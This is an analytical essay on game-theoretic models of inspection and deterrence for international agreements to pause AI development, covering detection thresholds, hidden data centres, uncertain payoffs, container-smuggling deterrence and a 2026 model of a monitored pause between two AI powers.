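So far, the state has cheated only to get ahead, but it might also cheat because it suspects its rival of cheating. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers this kind of fear where there is no agreement. It discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The commentary argues that the United States and China will each know that the other might have a fast takeoff that would be hard to detect. Each might then attack first, fearing that the other is about to.

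Under an agreement, a frightened state could start a covert project as insurance. Take a state with no wish to dominate, for which undetected cheating is worth only 1 even in a fast takeoff. It would, however, lose 91 if its rival won a fast takeoff in secret, and its own hidden project would prevent this. If r is the probability that the rival is cheating undetected and the chance of fast takeoff is 10 percent, the expected gain from cheating becomes

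1 + 0.1 × 91 × r = 1 + 9.1r.

If the state trusts its rival completely, the threshold is 10 percent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival has a hidden project, that fear alone raises the threshold to 38 percent.

Suppose two such states face each other, and the inspector catches cheating by either 30 percent of the time. If each expects the other to comply, the threshold is 10 percent, so both comply. If each expects the other to cheat, r is 70 percent and the threshold is 45 percent, so both cheat. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the result is a version of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, in which one country's attempt to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off.

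Better inspections make cheating riskier for each state and lower the chance that its rival is cheating undetected. In this example, once the detection probability exceeds about 41 percent, each state does best to comply even if it is sure that the other is cheating. An inspector therefore has good reason to aim above the simple threshold. It also has good reason to let both sides see how well its inspections work, because a state that does not know how often the inspector would catch its rival has to guess r and may guess too high.

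Fear also makes false alarms more dangerous. AI Frontiers gives an example in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Under an agreement, a state that made such a mistake could believe its rival had already cheated and start its own covert project.

### The route where detection is least likely

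All these thresholds are for a single detection probability, but a state can hide an AI project in several ways. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into four tasks:

- checking that the state reports the computing work in its declared data centres accurately;
- checking that this declared work follows the rules;
- checking that the declared data centres do no undeclared work;
- checking that the state has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

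A cheating state has to get past only one of these checks, and it will choose the one least likely to catch it. The detection probability of the whole system is therefore roughly the lowest of the four. If the four probabilities are 95, 90, 85 and 30 percent, the system catches a rational cheater 30 percent of the time, far below the threshold of 53 percent. Raising the 85 percent to 95 would not improve the system's detection probability, because the state would still choose the weakest check.

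Baker and colleagues add two qualifications. Some routes may be more burdensome for the state than others, so it may accept a higher risk of detection to avoid them. The gain may also differ between routes. Suppose a hidden data centre would be small and slow, so the expected gain from using one is 3 instead of 10. The threshold for that route is then 25 percent, and a detection probability of 30 percent is enough to deter the state from using it. The route that matters most is the one with the highest expected payoff for the state, which may not be the one where detection is least likely.

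A state could also combine small violations. If inspectors ignored fewer than 5,000 chips on any one route, a state could use 4,000 chips for undeclared work in its declared data centres and another 4,000 at hidden sites. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part of the inspector's work at perhaps half the overall limit.

Hidden data centres may well be the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a data centre becomes detectable at the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but this rests on a single analysis. Nobody has established the smallest site that inspectors could find, and there is little research on how a state might actively conceal one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the pessimistic assumption that a state could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

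Better algorithms, which reduce the number of chips a hidden site needs, can also come as a surprise. AI Frontiers cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior American policymakers said it surprised them, although DeepSeek was working in the open.

As a remedy, Baker and colleagues propose using several independent methods for each task. They describe six such layers: security features built into chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each extra layer on a route raises the chance of detection there, whereas across routes only the one with the lowest chance of detection matters. If three independent layers each have a 30 percent chance of finding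 a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, which is above the threshold of 53 percent. Two layers would give 51 percent, just below the threshold.

In the formula for detection over time, the detection rates of independent layers add up. An inspector could therefore reach the 0.083 findings a month in the earlier example with three layers that would each find a hidden project about once every three years. The three layers that depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) might be the most promising for hidden sites, because they do not require the inspector to know where the chips are. According to Baker and colleagues, they are also the quickest to put in place.

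But layers that depend on people may fail together. A state could staff a hidden site with a few loyal people, isolate them and train them to lie in interviews, which would weaken all three layers at once. The inspector might then have either a good chance of finding the site or almost none, without knowing which. Suppose the average detection rate would give a 53 percent chance of detection if it were known for certain, but the true rate is equally likely to be zero or twice the average. The chance of detection is then only 39 percent. An inspector that relied on the average would believe it was barely deterring the state, while the state, whose expected gain is still 10, would do better by cheating.

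An inspector with a limited budget should therefore shift effort from its strongest checks to its weakest. Avenhaus's finding that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is more profitable also applies. If an inspector finds a quarter as many violations in an hour of searching for hidden sites as in an hour of checking declared ones, and cheating is equally profitable at both, it should spend 80 percent of its time on hidden sites.

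## An inspector that does not know the state's payoff

So far, the state and its inspector have used the same odds of a fast takeoff and the same payoffs. In practice, only the state knows how much it wants to win and how much it fears losing control of its AI. In the earlier table, states with the same takeoff forecast had gains from cheating that ranged from −0.66 to +7.10, depending on these attitudes. A state knows roughly where it falls in that range, or thinks it does, but its inspector has to guess.

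Game theorists call this incomplete information and call the possible versions of a player its types. Here, a type is a state with a particular gain from cheating. The state knows its own type, but the inspector knows only how likely each type is.

*Inspector leadership with incomplete information* (1991), by Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir, models a game in which the inspector announces its plan first and the players do not know all of each other's payoffs.

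*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) covers the easier case, in which both sides know all the payoffs. As in the safeguards model, the inspector's best announced plan leaves the state indifferent between cheating and complying. If the gain and the penalty are both 9, that plan has a detection probability of 50 percent. But if the gain is really 10, the threshold is 53 percent, and a state facing a 50 percent chance of detection will cheat. An inspector that is unsure of the gain therefore needs a margin, and the size of that margin depends on the types of state it might face.

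### Two types of state

This section uses the same invented payoffs as before. The penalty is 9, and undetected cheating is worth 1 to nine in ten states (the low type) and 91 to the rest (the high type). The inspector cannot tell the types apart, so it has to announce one detection probability for both. Each type compares this probability with its own deterrence threshold, which is 10 percent for the low type and 91 percent for the high type.

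The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which the state itself doesn't know whether its gain is 1 or 91.

| Detection probability | A state that does not know its gain | Chance that a state that knows its gain cheats | Chance that it cheats and escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | cheats | 100% | 95% |
| 10% | cheats | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | cheats | 10% | 5% |
| 53% | complies | 10% | 4.7% |
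| 90% | complies | 10% | 1% |
| 91% | complies | 0% | 0% |

Any detection probability from 10 percent to just under 91 percent deters the low type but not the high type. An inspector that raises its detection probability from 10 to 90 percent therefore catches far more of the states that cheat but deters no additional states.

When the detection probability is below 53 percent, a state that does not know its gain is harder to deter than an informed one, because it cheats for certain when only one informed state in ten would. Above 53 percent it is easier to deter, because it complies while an informed state with a high gain still cheats. An inspector with a 60 percent detection probability would therefore prefer a state that, like the inspector, does not know the gain, and one with 30 percent would prefer an informed state.

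The flat stretch also affects how much the inspector should spend. Suppose, using invented figures, that each ten percentage points of detection probability cost it 1, and that it loses 100 if cheating goes undetected and 20 if cheating is detected. Its expected loss, including inspection costs, is 10.2 at a detection probability of 10 percent, 11 at 50 percent and 9.1 at 91 percent. If each point costs the same, the best choice is always one of the two thresholds. Here it is the higher one, but if inspections cost a quarter more, it would be the lower one.

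In this example, extra effort is at worst wasted. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) shows that it can also make the inspector worse off, even if both sides know all the payoffs. The inspector divides its effort among several sites, and the state chooses where to cheat. If effort is scarce, the inspector puts it all into the most tempting site, and the state cheats there. A little more effort makes that site no more attractive than the next one, so the state may cheat at either. If both sites matter equally to the inspector, half of the violations then happen at a site it hardly visits.

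### Can the inspector find out which type it faces?

Asking the state about its payoff will not help. No state will admit to a high gain from covert development if doing so brings more inspections, and every state will claim one if doing so brings rewards for complying.

The inspector could instead offer every state a reward and withdraw it if it detects a violation, which has the same effect as raising the penalty by the same amount. With a detection probability of 50 percent, the penalty would have to rise from 9 to 91 to deter the high type, so the reward would have to be worth 82. Nine times out of ten, it would go to a state that would have complied without it.

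A state's position in negotiations may give the inspector some information about its payoff. A high type has an obvious reason to refuse strict inspections, but a low type may also refuse them because it fears spying, as Khrushchev said he did in 1963. Suppose high types always refuse and low types refuse half the time. A refusal then raises the chance that the state is a high type only from 10 to 18 percent. Agreeing to inspections would be even weaker evidence of a state's type if high types also agreed because they expected the inspector to be suspicious of a refusal.

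Past behaviour is a better guide. According to *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on announced inspection plans, inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and this should influence what the inspector does. If the high type cheats every year and the inspector has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, one year without a detection lowers the chance that the state is a high type from 10 to 5.3 percent. With a 90 percent chance of detection, it falls to 1.1 percent. So a detection probability in the flat stretch still gives the inspector information about the state.

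But this works only if the high type has already started to cheat, because a state that is waiting for a better moment has the same clean record as one that will never cheat.

### Many types

Real governments would not fall into two groups. With many types, the inspector can use the formula for the largest gain that a given detection probability deters, L·p/(1 − p). The undeterred share is the probability that the state's gain is larger than this:

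undeterred share = P(G > L·p/(1 − p)).

In the two-type example this share falls in two steps. If gains vary smoothly, every increase in detection probability deters some additional states.

How quickly the share falls depends on how common very large gains are. Suppose, again for illustration, that the penalty is 9 and that gains follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of a gain above g is 1/g, for any g of at least 1. Half of all states would then gain more than 2, one in ten more than 10, and one in a hundred more than 100. The undeterred share is (1 − p)/(9p), so it halves whenever the odds of detection double.

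| Detection probability | Largest gain deterred | Undeterred share | Part of the average gain that belongs to undeterred states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 44% | 90% |
| 50% | 9 | 11% | 72% |
| 80% | 36 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 92% | 104 | 1% | 41% |
| 99% | 891 | 0.1% | 14% |

The last column counts every gain above 1,000 as 1,000. If the harm to other states is proportional to the gain, an inspector with a detection probability of 92 percent deters 99 states in 100 but prevents only 59 percent of the potential harm. Whether that is a success depends on whether the inspector cares more about how often states cheat or how bad the worst case would be.

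If the state does not know its gain either and has only the same distribution as the inspector, it compares its average gain with the penalty. Gains between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to this average. Gains between 10 and 100 are a tenth as likely but ten times as large, so they also contribute 2.3, as does every further tenfold range. If gains have no upper limit, the average is infinite, and no detection probability below 1 deters the state.

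No government would behave like this. Capping the value of victory removes the problem, as it did with tiny chances of enormous gains. If no gain counts for more than 1,000, the average gain is 7.9 and the threshold is 7.9/16.9, or 47 percent. With a cap of one million, the threshold is 62 percent.

The ceiling hardly matters for states that know their gain. At a detection probability of 50 percent, 11 percent of them cheat whether the ceiling is 1,000 or a million, because those states gain more than 9 in either case. A ceiling can therefore reassure an inspector only if the state does not yet know its own gain.

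### A state that waits to learn the speed of takeoff

A state that does not know its gain at first can learn it later. In the last section's example, with equal response windows and a 10 percent chance of fast takeoff, a detection probability of 53 percent deters a state that has to decide at once. But a state that can wait could comply at first, watch how AI progresses, and cheat only if takeoff turns out to be fast. It would then expect 0.47 × 91 − 0.53 × 9, or about 38, from cheating.

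To the inspector, a patient state therefore looks the same as one that knew its type all along. It cheats one time in ten at any detection probability between 10 and 91 percent. At 50 percent, starting a covert project at once is worth only 0.5 to the state, while waiting is worth 0.1 × 41 = 4.1, because by waiting it avoids risking punishment for a project that would gain it little.

A project that starts late has less time to get ahead, which could lower its gain in a fast takeoff. At a detection probability of 50 percent, waiting is still better than starting at once as long as the late project would gain more than 19. At 53 percent, a late project is worthwhile only if it would gain more than about 10. If a late start reduced the gain from 91 to less than about 10, a 53 percent detection probability would deter the state whether it waited or not.

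A late project would probably gain little if the state had to begin by collecting chips. In the earlier illustration based on *Agreements Have a Clock*, a hidden project with a tenth of a full-speed project's computing power took 33 months to finish even if it kept adding chips. A state that already had a large stock of computers, perhaps acquired legally, could start much faster. The inspector therefore has reason to watch idle chips as closely as busy ones, because they determine how much the state loses by waiting.

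If the inspector learns the speed of takeoff when the state does, it can also wait and adjust its inspections. It announces in advance that the detection probability will be 10 percent while takeoff looks slow and 91 percent if it looks fast, which deters both types. The average detection probability is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 91, or about 18 percent. A fixed detection probability of 18 percent would deter only the slow-takeoff type.

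An imperfect warning signal of fast takeoff would still be useful. Suppose it appears in 80 percent of fast takeoffs and, falsely, in 10 percent of slow ones. The state then cheats only if takeoff is fast and no signal appears, which happens 2 percent of the time. The average detection probability is 24 percent.

This plan saves less money than the averages suggest, because the inspector needs enough staff and instruments to reach 91 percent at short notice. The state may also learn how fast takeoff will be before the inspector does. During a pause nobody would be openly building more capable AI, so the best evidence about takeoff speed might come from secret experiments. A state that ran a few small ones could learn that takeoff was going to be fast while the inspector's signal still indicated a slow one.

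### Nuclear weapons in shipping containers

Models of port security also have to assume something about a cheat's payoff, and one expresses it in dollars. Fears that terrorists might smuggle a nuclear bomb into the United States in a shipping container led to demands to inspect every container. Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis asked in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011) whether inspecting fewer could be enough.

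In their game, the defender first chooses how many containers to inspect and whether to threaten retaliation. The threat can cover a successful attack, a foiled attempt or both. The smuggler then decides whether to try. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, restate the model and its best estimates:

- 12 million containers, at $30 for each inspection;
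- $3 trillion in damage from an attack;
- $500 million to $1 billion for the smuggler to acquire and smuggle one bomb;
- $2.98 trillion in retaliation costs to the smuggler after a successful attack;
- nothing or $50 billion in retaliation costs after a foiled attempt;
- a 50 to 100 percent chance that an inspection of the right container finds the bomb.

For one bomb, the model reduces to the threshold G/(G + L). The gain G is the damage minus both the cost of the bomb and the cost of retaliation after success. The penalty L is the cost of the bomb plus the cost of retaliation after failure. The next table applies the formula to these estimates, with a bomb cost of $1 billion.

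| Retaliation that the smuggler expects | Gain (G) | Penalty (L) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,999 billion | $1 billion | 99.97% |
| Only after a foiled attempt | $2,999 billion | $51 billion | 98% |
| Only after a successful attack | $19 billion | $1 billion | 95% |
| After either | $19 billion | $51 billion | 27% |

With perfect detectors, the defender in the last row has to inspect 27 percent of containers. With detectors that work half the time, it has to inspect 54 percent, and in the other three rows even inspecting every container would not deter the smuggler.

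Haphuriwat and colleagues conclude that partial inspection may be sufficient if the defender can credibly threaten costly retaliation. Otherwise the defender will probably need to inspect every container, and deterrence with partial inspection may be impossible in practice. They suggest that the defender's diplomatic stance on retaliation may matter at least as much as the percentage of containers inspected.

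If the defender cannot deter the smuggler, the best choice in the model is to inspect every container or none, depending on the cost. With these figures, it is to inspect them all. If an attempt is certain, inspecting one more container costs $30 and lowers the expected damage by $125,000 (half of $3 trillion divided by 12 million), even with detectors that work half the time. Inspecting all 12 million would cost $360 million. The demand for full inspection is therefore not unreasonable in this case, though its purpose is to catch the bomb rather than to deter the smuggler.

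### What the container model assumes about the attacker

The model assumes that the smuggler's gain equals the defender's damage in dollars, and that the defender knows this figure. This is convenient because the damage from a nuclear explosion is easier to estimate than how much a terrorist group wants to cause one. But the two could differ greatly, and the required detection probability of 27 percent in the last row is very sensitive to the smuggler's gain. The smuggler values the attack at $3 trillion and expects to lose $2.98 trillion through retaliation, which leaves only a small net gain for inspections to outweigh. If the smuggler valued the attack 10 percent more, the required detection probability would be 86 percent, and if it valued the attack 1 percent less, retaliation alone would deter it.

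Suppose the defender doesn't know the smuggler's valuation, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between $500 billion and $10 trillion. The range is the model's range for the damage, and the even spread is invented for illustration. With retaliation after both success and failure but no inspections, 74 percent of the possible smugglers would attack. Inspections with a 27 percent chance of detection would leave that figure at 74 percent, to the nearest whole number, and a 90 percent chance would lower it to 69 percent. Almost all the deterrence comes from retaliation, and inspections make a difference only to smugglers whose valuation is slightly above what retaliation would cost them.

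Haphuriwat and colleagues report that their observations are robust to assumptions about specific parameters. That seems right for the broad finding that partial inspection needs to be backed by heavy retaliation. The percentage of containers to inspect is much less certain, because it depends on the difference between two very large numbers that nobody can measure precisely.

The threat also has to be believable. Shan and Zhuang add a third stage, in which the defender decides whether to retaliate. It does so only if the reputation it would preserve and the public approval it would gain together outweigh the cost of retaliating. In their numerical examples, a defender that would not retaliate after a successful attack always has to inspect every container. They note that some terrorist groups may not care about retaliation, or may want to appear not to.

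A covert AI project resembles the smuggled bomb in that the state's gain depends on what happens to the state after the project succeeds. If the project brings a decisive advantage, the closest match is the first two rows of the table, where the smuggler expects no retaliation after success. In those rows, adding a $50 billion penalty for failure lowers the required detection probability only from 99.97 to 98 percent.

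## A 2026 model of a monitored pause between two AI powers

In the container model, the modeller chooses how much retaliation harms the smuggler. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, the economist Li Gan instead derives both the gain and the penalty from what two AI powers could win or lose if cheating restarted the race between them. Gan assumed the payoffs and writes that no evidence guides the most important ones. The dates in the results therefore matter less than what makes them earlier or later.

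In the model, two countries consider pausing the development of more capable AI for 36 months while they continue their safety research. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower accepts, both pay for it in advance. Each country then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances, monitoring may reveal this in time for the other to choose between restarting its own programme and continuing to wait.

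### Four outcomes and one threshold

Each country values its survival at 1 and sole strategic control at a further 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of the control, worth 2. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value, and its probability is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

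| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate: both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Break out: it advances and the other never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wait: it pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses or advances. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

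With monitoring, a country that cheats risks ending up in the race. Compared with complying, it gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if the other country finds out in time. The deterrence threshold is then

p* = 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) = 32%,

which is the classical formula G/(G + L). To reach it, the inspector must expect ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, findings within the response window.

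The threshold is low because a renewed race would carry a penalty of 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from extra development costs. But a breakout at this threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time. At the start of the pause, the inspector would need 31 months on average to find a covert project, almost as long as the pause itself.

### Why the response window shrinks

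If the follower breaks out, the response window is the time it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. At the start of the pause, this window is 12 months, twice the leader's six-month lead, because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as it catches up.

Suppose that the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month and that learning closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever remains. It then catches up after

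ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where u is the ratio of its progress from learning to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. The catch-up time is (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u times the lead. For this to be 2, u has to be about 3.9, so learning must supply about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan obtains the 81 percent in the full model in much the same way, by working back from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had suggested. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the simple formula would give 58 percent.

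In the model, each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which by the square-root rule doubles the pace of research every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years does its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day, but its catch-up time falls by only about half, because more chips don't help it learn faster from the leader.

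| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required detection probability is 32 percent in every row because the payoffs do not change. Only the time available for detection changes, and the inspector has to find violations faster as the agreement gets older. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, the critical time does not shrink with the age of the agreement.

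An inspectorate that fixed its detection goal at the outset, as the IAEA does for each type of nuclear material, would therefore eventually detect cheating too late. A goal of detecting cheating within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that started cheating a year later would overtake the leader in less than ten months. Comparing the two countries' best AI systems would not warn the inspectorate of this, since the follower stays exactly six months behind as long as both comply.

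A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still lose the race to takeoff. Gan calculates that if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen level. The leader then restarts and still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. If only the first country to complete takeoff gets a decisive advantage, the follower gains little by cheating. The model applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it before either side completes takeoff.

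### The price of monitoring

In the model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the detection rate, m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Each country will therefore accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The rate needed to deter exceeds this limit once the response window is shorter than 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

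Monitoring could still deter after that, but it would cost too much. In month 24, a country that pays for enough monitoring gets 0.70 from cooperating, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

Gan shows how far the date moves when the inputs change:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. From then on, the pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies.
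- If it costs twice as much, neither country would pay enough for deterrence even on the first day.
- If a country needs one month to restart its programme, the agreement holds until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, it also holds until month 10.9.

The countries could also make the agreement more valuable by committing to the same safety research and having inspectors verify it, which would make a pause safer. In Gan's illustration, the risk of catastrophe while both comply falls from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. As in the simple game, a more valuable agreement lowers the threshold, here from 32 to 27 percent. The agreement then holds until month 25.5, whereas the pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China cooperate, lasts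 five years.

### Where takeoff speed enters

Gan also runs the model with a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, and the end of cooperation moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The slower run keeps the same payoffs, cost of monitoring and initial catch-up time of 12 months, which largely determine the date, so the small change doesn't show that takeoff speed hardly matters. A head start would probably be more valuable in a faster takeoff, but the comparison leaves out this effect.

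Takeoff speed has a clearer role when the two countries are equally capable and have the same computing power. A secret project then takes the lead on its first day, so the model needs another definition of success. Gan assumes that a breakout becomes decisive when the project has made as much progress as a full-speed project makes in the first D months of takeoff. After d months of the pause, the response window is

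w = 12·log₂(1 + (2^(D/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)).

For example, if D is 12 months, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause and 12·log₂(1.5), or 7.0 months, a year later.

| Lead that makes a breakout decisive (D) | Window after 12 months of the pause | Window after 24 months | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | never starts |
| 9 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | month 5.7 |
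| 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | month 22.8 |

If a state wins a decisive advantage only by completing takeoff, D is the length of takeoff, and the last row describes the 18-month takeoff in Gan's main case. With the same payoffs and the same cost of monitoring, the formula gives an agreement that lasts until month 46 if takeoff takes 36 months, provided that the countries plan a long enough pause. If takeoff takes six months, the agreement can't start.

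Closer rivals are harder to monitor, even if one is still behind. At the start of the pause, a follower with a six-month lag and as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as many findings per month, which is more than either country would pay for at the original price. At half the price, an agreement could at least begin.

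### When the prize grows, so does the penalty

In a fast takeoff, control might be worth far more than 4. If it is worth 40 and everything else in the model stays the same, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 21 − 0.2 = 18.7, a successful breakout 0.8 × 41 − 0.8 = 32, and the race 0.6 × 21 − 0.8 = 11.8. The gain from cheating is then 13.3 and the penalty is 6.9, so the threshold rises from 32 to 66 percent. The next table compares this with a case where the penalty stays at 1.5 regardless of the prize.

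| Value of control | Gain (G) | Penalty (L) in the model | Threshold with that penalty | Threshold if the penalty stays at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% | 32% |
| 40 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 66% | 90% |
| 400 | 139.3 | 60.9 | 69.6% | 99% |

For any value of control Z, the gain is 0.35Z − 0.7 and the penalty is 0.15Z + 0.9. As Z grows, their ratio approaches 0.35 to 0.15, so the threshold approaches 70 percent but never passes it. A country that complies keeps half of the control and risks losing that half if its cheating restarts the race, so its possible loss also grows with Z.

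This is a version of von Stengel's penalty that is proportional to the gain, and it does not require other states to devise a punishment as large as a decisive advantage. An inspector with a 70 percent detection probability would not need to know the value of control.

A larger prize can also make the agreement last longer, because each country gains more from cooperating and so will pay for more monitoring. If control is worth 40 and the cost of monitoring stays the same, the shortest response window at which cooperation works falls from 6.89 to 4.2 months, and the agreement holds until about month 32, the end of the period the game covers.

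The limit of 70 percent also helps when nobody knows how fast takeoff will be. If control is worth 40 in a fast takeoff and 4 in a slow one, and both countries put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10 percent, the expected gain is 1.96 and the expected penalty is 2.04. The threshold is 49 percent if the inspector is equally likely to detect cheating in both cases.

How much these results can reassure an inspector depends on whether the cheating government believes a race is dangerous. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent however many countries advance, its only penalty from a race is the 0.6 in extra development costs, whatever control is worth. The threshold therefore rises towards 100 percent as control becomes more valuable. It is 67 percent if control is worth 4 and 97 percent if control is worth 40.

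The model also assumes that half of the control is worth half as much as all of it. A government that wants dominance may value sole control more highly than that. If it still values shared control at 2 but values sole control at 40, the gain from cheating is 29.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the threshold is 95 percent.

The race is also a weaker punishment for the country that expects to do worse in it. If the leader would get 60 percent of the control instead of 50, whether in a race or under the agreement, the follower's threshold rises from 32 to 43 percent. Gan finds that the agreement then holds only until month 2.9.

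### Would the other country really restart the race?

Detection deters cheating only if the country that discovers it responds. In the basic game it does, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. More generally, Gan shows that a country responds when the share of control it can expect to recover by restarting development, allowing for the risk of catastrophe, exceeds the extra development cost plus the extra risk to its survival. With the original payoffs, the expected recovery is 1.2 and the combined cost and risk are 0.8.

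The threat fails if a race is too dangerous. If the other payoffs stay the same, a country prefers to wait once the risk of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53 percent. Even perfect inspection would then not deter cheating, since the cheater gets 3.2 whether or not anyone finds out.

The risks in the game are lower than those in Gan's simulation of takeoff, where a race between the two countries leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time and a full 36-month pause leaves a 2.3 percent risk. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, no amount of monitoring deters at first. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, because safety research during the pause has by then made a race more survivable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

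It is hard to see how two governments would get through the first six months of such an agreement, because nothing enforces the pause until safety research done during it makes the threat credible.

A lower risk does not solve the problem either. If a leading country that developed AI at full speed faced a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of the simulation's 75 percent, a race between the two countries would carry a 28 percent risk. The threat to restart development would be credible from the first day, but cooperation would be worth much less. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement would hold for only the first few days. At half that cost, it would hold until month 5.3.

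Monitored agreements may therefore work best when governments consider a race dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that they would rather lose than race. No measurement shows whether an AI race falls in that range. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it "for the sake of example" and stresses great uncertainty about takeoff speed and the difficulty of controlling AI.

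A large prize makes the threat to restart the race more credible. If control is worth 40, a country would restart unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded 93 percent. A fast takeoff could make the threat more or less credible, because it could raise both the prize and the danger.

Even a credible threat does not guarantee cooperation. If a country expects its rival to cheat, it gets 1.0 by racing and between 0.6 and 1.0 by pausing, depending on whether it detects the rival in time. It therefore races, however good the monitoring is. In the earlier example of two frightened states, a detection probability above 41 percent was enough to make both comply because a detected cheater faced a separate punishment. In this model the only punishment is a race, which a country already expects if it thinks its rival will cheat.

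### What the model leaves out

Gan lists several simplifications. The game covers one review of the agreement at a time. Repeated reviews could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today would lose the benefits of cooperating later. Computing power grows at a fixed rate, although countries might invest more or less during a pause. Governments are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected payoffs. In the model, a catastrophe can happen only at the end. If a catastrophe could happen at any time, late detection would hurt the cheater less, and deterrence would need more monitoring.

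Every finding in the model is also true and public. A false alarm could restart a race that neither side wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a false alarm during the response window is 10 percent and that a compliant country loses the full 1.5 when one occurs. By the formula for false alarms in safeguards, the threshold rises from 32 to 39 percent. False alarms also make the agreement worth less to both countries, so they will pay for less monitoring.

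### Inspectors also see secrets

In Gan's model, a country accepts any level of monitoring if it gets enough in return. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the greater obstacle is what inspectors learn. Monitoring must reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the first side would rather use the information to attack or outarm the other. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

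They support the argument with three historical cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security service that guarded him. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Saddam feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. His fear had some basis, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

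Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, and Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty succeeded partly because the two sides agreed on a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

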